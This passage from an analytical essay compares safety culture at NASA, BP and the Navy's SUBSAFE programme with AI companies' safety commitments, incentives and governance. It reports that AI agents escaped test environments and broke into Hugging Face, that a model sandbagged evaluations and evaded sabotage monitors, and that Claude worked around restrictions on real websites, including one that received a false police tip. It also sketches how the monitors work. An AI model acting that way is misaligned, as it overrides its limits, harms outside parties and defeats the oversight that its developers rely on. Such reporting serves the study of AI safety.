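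The case is weaker evidence about sincere leaders. The directors described the chief executive, John Stumpf, as an optimist who refused to believe that the sales model was seriously flawed. But they also found that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had resisted scrutiny, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The directors also had an interest in the outcome, since they were partly investigating their own oversight.

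### How the US Navy kept its submarines safe

The best counterexample began with a similar disaster, the sinking of the submarine USS Thresher during a deep dive off New England on 10 April 1963, which killed all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that about 3,000 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints were exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of these joints, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were no better, more than 400 joints may have been defective.

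The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. For those parts, the Navy requires recorded measurements or test results that someone else can verify, not just an engineer's confidence. It will not certify a submarine without this evidence.

SUBSAFE also separates three kinds of authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. Engineers in a separate technical authority decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager may choose only among the options they approve. A third group checks that the work meets the requirements. Its auditors inspect each submarine before certifying it, and visit the shipyards and suppliers to see whether their procedures work. This is close to the veto supported by the multitask model, but the reviewers also gather evidence throughout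 construction.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. In 2005 the certified USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed and still reached the surface, although one sailor died.

Better technology must explain part of this record, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. But technology alone did not protect the Soviet and Russian navies, which lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea over the same period. The American nuclear navy also has a separate reactor safety programme with an excellent record. *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman* (2007) reports that its ships had travelled more than 128 million miles since 1953. Bowman ran that programme for eight years, so he is not a neutral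 witness, but a poor safety record would be hard to hide.

SUBSAFE has had its own problems. In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed whether discipline had slipped and created a more independent audit office. More recently, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma admitted to three decades of falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The auditors had missed it. No submarine is known to have failed as a result, perhaps partly because the programme does not rely on any single check.

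### How much AI companies can learn from this

Because inquiries study failures, they can make cost pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 90% of companies are under strong pressure to cut costs. Investigators would then expect to find that pressure in about 90% of accidents even if it had no effect on safety. The comparison between BP's refineries is more informative because it includes some that didn't explode, but it covers only five sites in one company.

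Hindsight is a related problem. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and a search on that scale would probably turn up something alarming at almost any refinery. This is less of a concern for Texas City, because before the explosion its managers predicted a death in writing and outside consultants described the cause. Hindsight is harder to rule out in the case of the shuttle foam, because dozens of successful landings made the managers' judgement look reasonable at the time.

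The inquiries are also less independent of one another than they appear, and investigators who share a theory of accidents will tend to find the causes they expect. Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia board's chapter on the parallels with Challenger, so the board's agreement with her theory doesn't independently confirm it. The Chemical Safety Board modelled its work on the Columbia inquiry, and two members of the Baker Panel had worked on that inquiry.

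We therefore can't use these reports to estimate how often incentives defeat sincere rules, but they do show how it can happen. At Texas City and NASA, experienced people who did not want anyone to die accepted growing danger because the schedule and budget were urgent and the evidence of danger was ambiguous. The Navy's submarine programme and the refinery manager who refused the cuts show that this outcome is not inevitable. Sincerity seems to have helped most where someone had the authority to act on it.

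AI companies change faster than any of these organisations did. The Texas City refinery deteriorated over more than a decade, whereas Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026. Some revisions reflect learning, as some of NASA's did. But when both the models and the rules change every few months, it is harder to notice that a company now accepts something it would have rejected a year earlier. A run of safe releases is also weaker evidence of future safety than a run of safe shuttle flights, because each new model may have abilities the last one lacked.

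A bigger difference is that AI companies have no agreed way to measure how close they are to a catastrophe. NASA could measure erosion in fractions of a millimetre, and BP could count leaks. AI companies have some comparable figures, such as the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses, but they could easily repeat the mistake BP made with injury rates. A model that refuses more requests for help with cyberattacks is safer in one respect, but its refusals are little evidence of whether it would sabotage safety research.

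The cases also differ in regulation, though less than one might expect. Federal law already required refineries to analyse their hazards, but inspectors visited Texas City several times before 2005 without recognising the danger of a catastrophe. AI companies face newer and mostly lighter rules. They also face rivals who could overtake them within months, a pressure the Navy did not have when it held a submarine in port.

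An AI company could still copy part of SUBSAFE now. The Navy chose only one kind of disaster to certify submarines against, listed the parts that could cause or prevent it, and required checkable evidence for each. Protection against theft of a model's weights would suit this approach, because engineers can list the systems that hold the weights and outsiders can test them by trying to break in. Nobody can yet write a similar list for a model that hides its intentions, so an independent authority would have to rely much more on judgement in that case.

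## Whether AI companies have kept costly safety commitments

Since 2023, AI companies have made dozens of public safety promises. Some take a few days of staff time to keep, while others can delay a product for weeks or use chips that could be training the next model. If incentives weaken sincere promises, as the accident investigations suggest, companies should keep the less demanding ones much more often. Companies have roughly followed this pattern, but in August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable research, for reasons that are open to dispute.

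### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft, and label AI-made audio and images. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

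In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question using the companies' own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

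The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | Main burden of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Small, and none for companies that make neither |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Staff time, and admitting weaknesses |
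| Research risks to society | 55% | Researchers and computing power |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | Telling rivals and officials useful facts |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Expert testers, and time before a launch |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Research that may never make money |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Modest payments, and some embarrassment |
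| Protect model weights | 23% | Security staff, and slower work for researchers |

Wang and colleagues did not estimate these burdens, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Companies scored highest on labelling, partly because the researchers gave full marks to the half that made no audio or image models. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them already followed an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and hidden labels do little to deter an image generator's customers.

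Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, by either of the two averages the researchers report. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest scores among the leading developers were two points out of three, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The average is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the table because the researchers score the data company Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in the other.

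A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and some signatories barely develop models. However, at least one company earned each of the three points from public documents, so most of the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Companies seem to have kept the promises that helped their business and neglected some inexpensive ones that did not, so expense also doesn't fully explain their record. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which is also good advertising. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would not have been expensive. Half scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, even though such schemes work better when people know about them.

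It is also hard to tell how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that had been testing its models since before 2023 would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise. The seven original companies averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for.

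### Safety reports that came late

Publishing a safety report looks like one of the easier promises, because the company should already have done the tests. Google scored 86% on public reporting in the White House study, which covered evidence up to December 2024. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results). The card appeared about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety, but the public used the model during those weeks without being able to see the results.

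xAI was slower. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would finish it within three months, but it took until August. It released Grok 4 on 9 July and published the model card on 20 August, six weeks later.

Neither company risked much by writing these documents. But a report due at launch can delay the launch if it isn't ready, so a company racing its competitors will be tempted to publish it afterwards. A late report is less useful because outsiders can't object before people start using the model. Until the report comes out, they also can't tell whether the company finished its tests before launch.

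Google and xAI both did better later in 2025, publishing model cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to publish a report by the time they release a new model, so publishing on time is no longer good evidence that a company keeps its voluntary promises.

### A security standard revised eight days before it applied

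Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was a harder promise to keep. It required the company to protect its model weights from most potential thieves, and an earlier version of the policy included Anthropic's own employees in that group. On 14 May 2025, the company excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These people may make up a large share of an AI company's technical staff.

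Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to strengthen its defences against its own staff, delay the model, or explain why it thought it already complied.

In Anthropic's defence, the old wording was unclear enough that its own staff disagreed about it, and Karnofsky thought the strictest reading unrealistic. Anthropic also recorded the change in the policy's public change log. But Anthropic had more than a year and a half to notice that the requirement was unrealistic, and narrowed it only when the requirement was about to apply.

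The new wording also gave people outside the company less protection than they might have expected. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to earn a point in the White House study for a programme to detect insider threats, which it had described as part of its security standard. Anthropic could keep the programme under the May 2025 wording, but it no longer promised that its defences would stop the insiders best placed to steal a model.

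This fits the test for a failed revision because Anthropic removed a requirement shortly before it became a burden and did not replace it with anything equally protective. The timing does not show bad faith, because people also find a rule's flaws while preparing to apply it. A company can make such a correction more credible by publishing its reasons in advance and asking an outsider to confirm that the old rule was unworkable.

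### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the most expensive safety promises when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Chips running safety experiments can't train or run products at the same time, so keeping the pledge would leave less computing power for the rest of the business.

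The team apparently never received that much. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never came close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both its leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

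The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI meant by its 20% pledge. Quartz reports that one of Fortune's sources said the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 200 a year later, the team would get 20 units a year under the first reading, or 10% of the new total. Under the second, it would get 5 units a year, or 2.5%, which is not very far above the New Yorker's figure.

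OpenAI could also have argued that it had until 2027 to provide the rest. It did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment, though it did say that it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible merit in the change but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building models may have more influence than a separate team. But the reorganisation does not show how much computing power the team got.

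These reports rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have left the company unhappy. If their account is wrong, OpenAI could easily disprove it by publishing how much computing power the team used. Its pledge didn't require it to report this, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only when insiders talked to journalists.

### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

The best counterexample also comes from OpenAI, and it began with a failure. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before 7 August 2026, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). In one escape, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting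 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Soon after, OpenAI found that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. The two events led the company to stop several kinds of work.

| Work that stopped | For how long | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until OpenAI had cleared each one, over several weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
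| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Stronger safety and security requirements for training |
| Astra work that did not meet new security controls | From 7 August until each activity complied | Possible Critical capability |
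| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | None given separately |

OpenAI only partly paused Astra's development. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and used the results to decide whether larger runs could go ahead. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first, so some other research had to wait longer.

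The expense is hard to judge because OpenAI's announcements don't give a total in money. The clearest figure is the extra fifth of computing power that monitoring uses. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring continues for as long as OpenAI runs such models, so its expense could eventually exceed the cost of a two-week pause.

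Testing the safeguards was probably much less expensive than delay and continuous monitoring. OpenAI estimates that running Astra for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older type of AI chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, not counting the models that carried out the attacks.

OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Nobody outside the company can say how much later Astra came out as a result, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The delay was probably short, since the release came less than four weeks after the first warning, but even a few weeks can matter to a company competing to have the best model.

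### How OpenAI applied its framework to the release

OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell below the Critical threshold, whose definition refers in part to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

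OpenAI's own experts had stronger evidence. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also needed less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, although it could have pointed to Irregular's results, asked whether two systems counted as "many", and called for more tests.

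OpenAI was less strict about the Critical standard that its framework required before development could continue. The system card for Astra describes many safeguards but gives no general standard for deciding whether they are good enough. The company wrote a fuller internal report, which its Safety Advisory Group used when recommending release, and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. OpenAI's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient.

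Evidence supported that decision. Four private security organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company added further protections in response. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model a very difficult task on which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Astra's predecessor tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

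Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model may recognise the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to underperform in an evaluation, Astra did so without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

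OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring of customers' use also had two gaps. The monitoring ran while the model worked, so harm could occur before it intervened. For some requests from software developers, it could raise an alert but not automatically stop the model.

OpenAI restricted who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. It released the model first to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restrictions made the product less useful to some customers, a sacrifice that a sincere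 framework should sometimes require.

### Whether the framework or the break-in forced the pause

OpenAI had just let its own agents break into another company's systems. Customers, governments and the companies that worked with it could see that its controls had failed, so it would have had to tighten them whatever its policy, and even without one. The timing supports this explanation. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the break-in, and according to its system card, the first strict controls came before the finding about Astra. The framework can't have caused measures that OpenAI adopted before it thought a model might be Critical.

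The framework more plausibly explains some of what OpenAI did later. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, then extended monitoring from training and evaluations to all of Astra's work with tools, encrypted its copies of the model, and applied its strictest security rules to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so OpenAI could have tightened its test environments and carried on with the model much as before.

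OpenAI's staff also presented the measures as more than damage control. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company, which had an obvious interest in saying so, said it was raising its standards as models grew more capable and not simply reacting to the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by Mowshowitz, when he said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If OpenAI's leaders feared that they could not control their models, they had a selfish reason to slow down as well as a public-spirited one.

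The Critical label is also ambiguous evidence. It brought extra obligations and attention from the government, which OpenAI told about the delay. But potential customers could also learn from it that OpenAI had built an exceptionally powerful model. And after the break-in, a lower classification would have embarrassed OpenAI if Astra had later done something similar.

The break-in probably explains the most expensive interruptions to training, while the framework explains part of the extra protection for Astra and made it harder for OpenAI to keep quiet about the danger. The two may also have reinforced each other, since a manager who wanted stricter controls in August could cite both a written rule and a recent example of what happens without them. Engineers at BP and NASA often had the rule but no example that convinced their superiors.

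The episode is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would follow the same rule in a quiet year. It also shows a weakness in the framework, since the company had not judged the model behind the break-in dangerous enough to monitor. For models at the High cyber level, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale use inside the company, but it did not make clear whether that covered a model during a test. If OpenAI complied, the rule left out one of the situations in which a model could do the most damage.

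OpenAI's framework would face a harder test if it required a long delay when there had been no recent scandal and a rival was about to launch. A shorter delay that OpenAI could trace to a specific requirement would also be useful evidence, especially if someone outside the company could confirm when work stopped and what had to change before it resumed.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

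In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the city's police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and did not obviously break a promise in its safety framework. The delay in detection matters because Anthropic, having given up its pause commitment, now relies heavily on monitoring and public risk reports, and it cannot report a risk it hasn't noticed. If an action on a police website could go undetected for weeks, a model trying to hide its actions might avoid detection for longer.

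Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which went further than correcting the individual tests. Many customers use Claude to work on the open web, so tests without internet access resemble real use less closely, and models may recognise them as tests more easily. Until Anthropic can restore access safely or build convincing substitutes, it has to accept less realistic evidence about how its models behave or take longer to collect it.

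## How pay, deadlines and dissent shape safety decisions in AI companies

Outsiders can establish what AI companies did more easily than why they did it. At Texas City, investigators could read the refinery's bonus plan, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a comparable document. The evidence on whether rewards have the same effect in these companies comes from a stock-market filing, some governance rules and accounts from people who have worked there.

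### What the companies reward

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Each of its seven co-founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. A 1% change in that price makes each founder about $200 million richer or poorer, whereas Dario Amodei's salary is $1.4 million a year.

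In 2026 Anthropic granted Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, about 2.9 million stock units each, on top of options. They receive the units in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as they stay. That gives them a reason to protect the company's long-term value, which a serious accident would damage. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal financial motive. But the pledges are not legally binding, and someone who plans to fund good causes with shares still wants them to be worth a lot.

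Paying people in shares rewards speed only if investors value speed. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week delay, so its leaders can't assume that caution will lower the price.

Anthropic's lease commitments may put more pressure on it than its share price. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the leases would take more than six years of revenue, although revenue had grown 45% in three months. Anthropic could afford a short pause, since it had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale and expected to keep another $117 billion from it. A pause of years would be harder to afford, because the company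 would owe rent whether or not it had a new model to sell.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Staff therefore have a commercial goal of developing an ability that Anthropic's safety framework treats as a danger. This may make it easier for them to announce that a model has reached the framework's threshold for that ability, and harder to say that the safeguards aren't ready.

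Less is public about OpenAI, which is not yet listed on the stock market. In 2024, former employees said it had made people who resigned sign away their right to criticise it or risk losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. This condition tied pay to silence unusually directly, and OpenAI later dropped it.

Neither company publishes how many shares a typical safety researcher holds, whether staff earn more when a product ships on time, or how a finding that delays a launch affects the performance review of the person who made it. Karnofsky expects missed safety goals to hurt performance reviews at Anthropic, which suggests that safety counts there, but outsiders don't know how much. In terms of the two-task model, they know that the founders' reward for commercial success is enormous, but not how large the engineers' is or whether anyone is rewarded for safety.

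### Who can slow a release

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive shares that vote only on limited matters.

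Anthropic warned that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, in a passage quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

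Public shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's leaders for delaying a model, so fear of such a vote, a common explanation for rushed releases, can't explain one at Anthropic. Its leaders still need customers, lenders and staff, all of whom can go elsewhere. Google, for example, mostly lacks voting rights, but it had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to another $10 billion after the share sale if certain conditions were met.

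Anthropic expressly denied the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), although the trust's members seem well placed to hold a veto because they don't profit from launches. The trust can replace directors, but that is a slow way to influence a decision due within weeks. In October its members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders can overrule them with the support of employees, who may own shares too.

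The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the decision. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders of Anthropic. A founder has the standing to stop a launch, which NASA's safety staff never had. But the argument for a veto assumes it goes to someone whose wealth does not depend on the product, and few people's wealth depends on it more than that of a founder with a $20 billion stake.

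| Part of the incentive system | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' pay | Mostly shares, some of which they receive only if they stay | Little public detail |
| Ordinary staff's pay | Amounts in shares not public | Amounts in shares not public |
| Approval of releases | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule |
| Safety staff's managers | No full account public | A head of safety; no full account public |
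| Safety in performance reviews | Probably counts; weight not public | Not public |

### What people who left have said

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is especially relevant because he helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years, he announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed.

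Robinson blames a culture of trial and error, in which OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and he doesn't think one more rule would solve this. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with backup systems that catch human error. Rasmussen's work suggests that backup systems would not be enough without the change in culture, since steady cost pressure weakens them too.

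OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had some evidence for this. It had taken measures over Astra and had recently cancelled a model after tests revealed safety problems, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But Robinson describes a company that learns by trial and error, and such a company would also pause after an accident or an alarming test. His complaint is that OpenAI takes too little care before something goes wrong.

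Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, but he described a different problem at each. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff's sense of mission adds to the pressure to move fast.

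*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

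If Marks is right about senior staff, ignorance does not explain why Anthropic keeps going. His account fits the view that incentives override sincere intentions better than the view that nobody meant the policies seriously. It also fits the possibility that leaders weighed the risk and honestly concluded that stopping alone would make things worse. Executives at both companies have also argued in their defence that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan notes that when more powerful models don't follow those intentions, the consequences can also be worse.

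Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). His testimony is stronger than most because several other people said that OpenAI had refused his team much of the computing power it had promised. When another group of insiders complained that June, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board committee on safety, according to *OpenAI insiders' call* (Axios, 2024).

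But Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left the same week, gave a very different impression of OpenAI in his farewell, writing that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Forlini (2026) collected the competing accounts of the dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

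| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by the person's account | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |

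OpenAI's public account is less specific. It said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the decision to METR or the break-in.

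Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press. They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the case to justify giving outside evaluators less access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already written to OpenAI in September about reports that the company had limited the independent audit.

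Critics stress that two days before the news broke, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside evaluator. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral either.

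The critics' reading has not been established. An AI company has good reason to restrict sensitive information, since a leak could help thieves or rivals, and working on safety does not give anyone a right to ignore those restrictions. An employer also often can't publish its full case against a former employee. The outcome the three feared most did not happen, since OpenAI gave METR and others inside access in November.

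OpenAI has not shown that its own reading is right either. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, discussed the issue in a post quoted in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal just any technical secret, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI could show its evidence to an independent reviewer without publishing it. The reviewer could also check whether people on product teams had kept their jobs after similar breaches, which would be the best sign of whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly.

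The effect on remaining staff depends less on who is right than on how clearly OpenAI explains the dismissal. Safety researchers there have to talk to outside evaluators, and a colleague has now lost his job, by his account because of how he did that. Unless they know what OpenAI thinks he did wrong, their safest course is to share less than the rules allow. OpenAI could cause this without intending to.

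### Where staff can take a concern

Anthropic describes three ways for employees to raise safety concerns. They can use an emergency system to report harmful uses of its products, a general forum to suggest improvements, or an anonymous channel to report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel is valuable because employees can use it without going through a manager who wants a launch to go ahead.

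There is no public record of how many reports Anthropic has received this way or what it did about them. If nobody uses the channel, there may be nothing to report, or people may not trust it. Anonymity may also give little protection in practice. If only four people have seen a test result, a complaint about it probably came from one of them.

More fundamentally, the channel covers only breaches of the policy, and Anthropic's policy now contains fewer promises that the company could breach. An employee could have reported a failure to pause under the old version, but under the current one, going ahead with weak safeguards may break no rule as long as the company explains itself in a Risk Report. The channel would not cover Coxon's complaint that the whole company is in a race, because being in a race does not breach the policy.

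Hubinger and Marks endorsed a harsh criticism of their industry under their own names just over two months before Anthropic's share sale. This is modest evidence of a culture that tolerates dissent, but both were senior, and in their posts they did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. A junior engineer who tried to stop a particular launch would be taking a bigger risk.

### How much insiders can tell us

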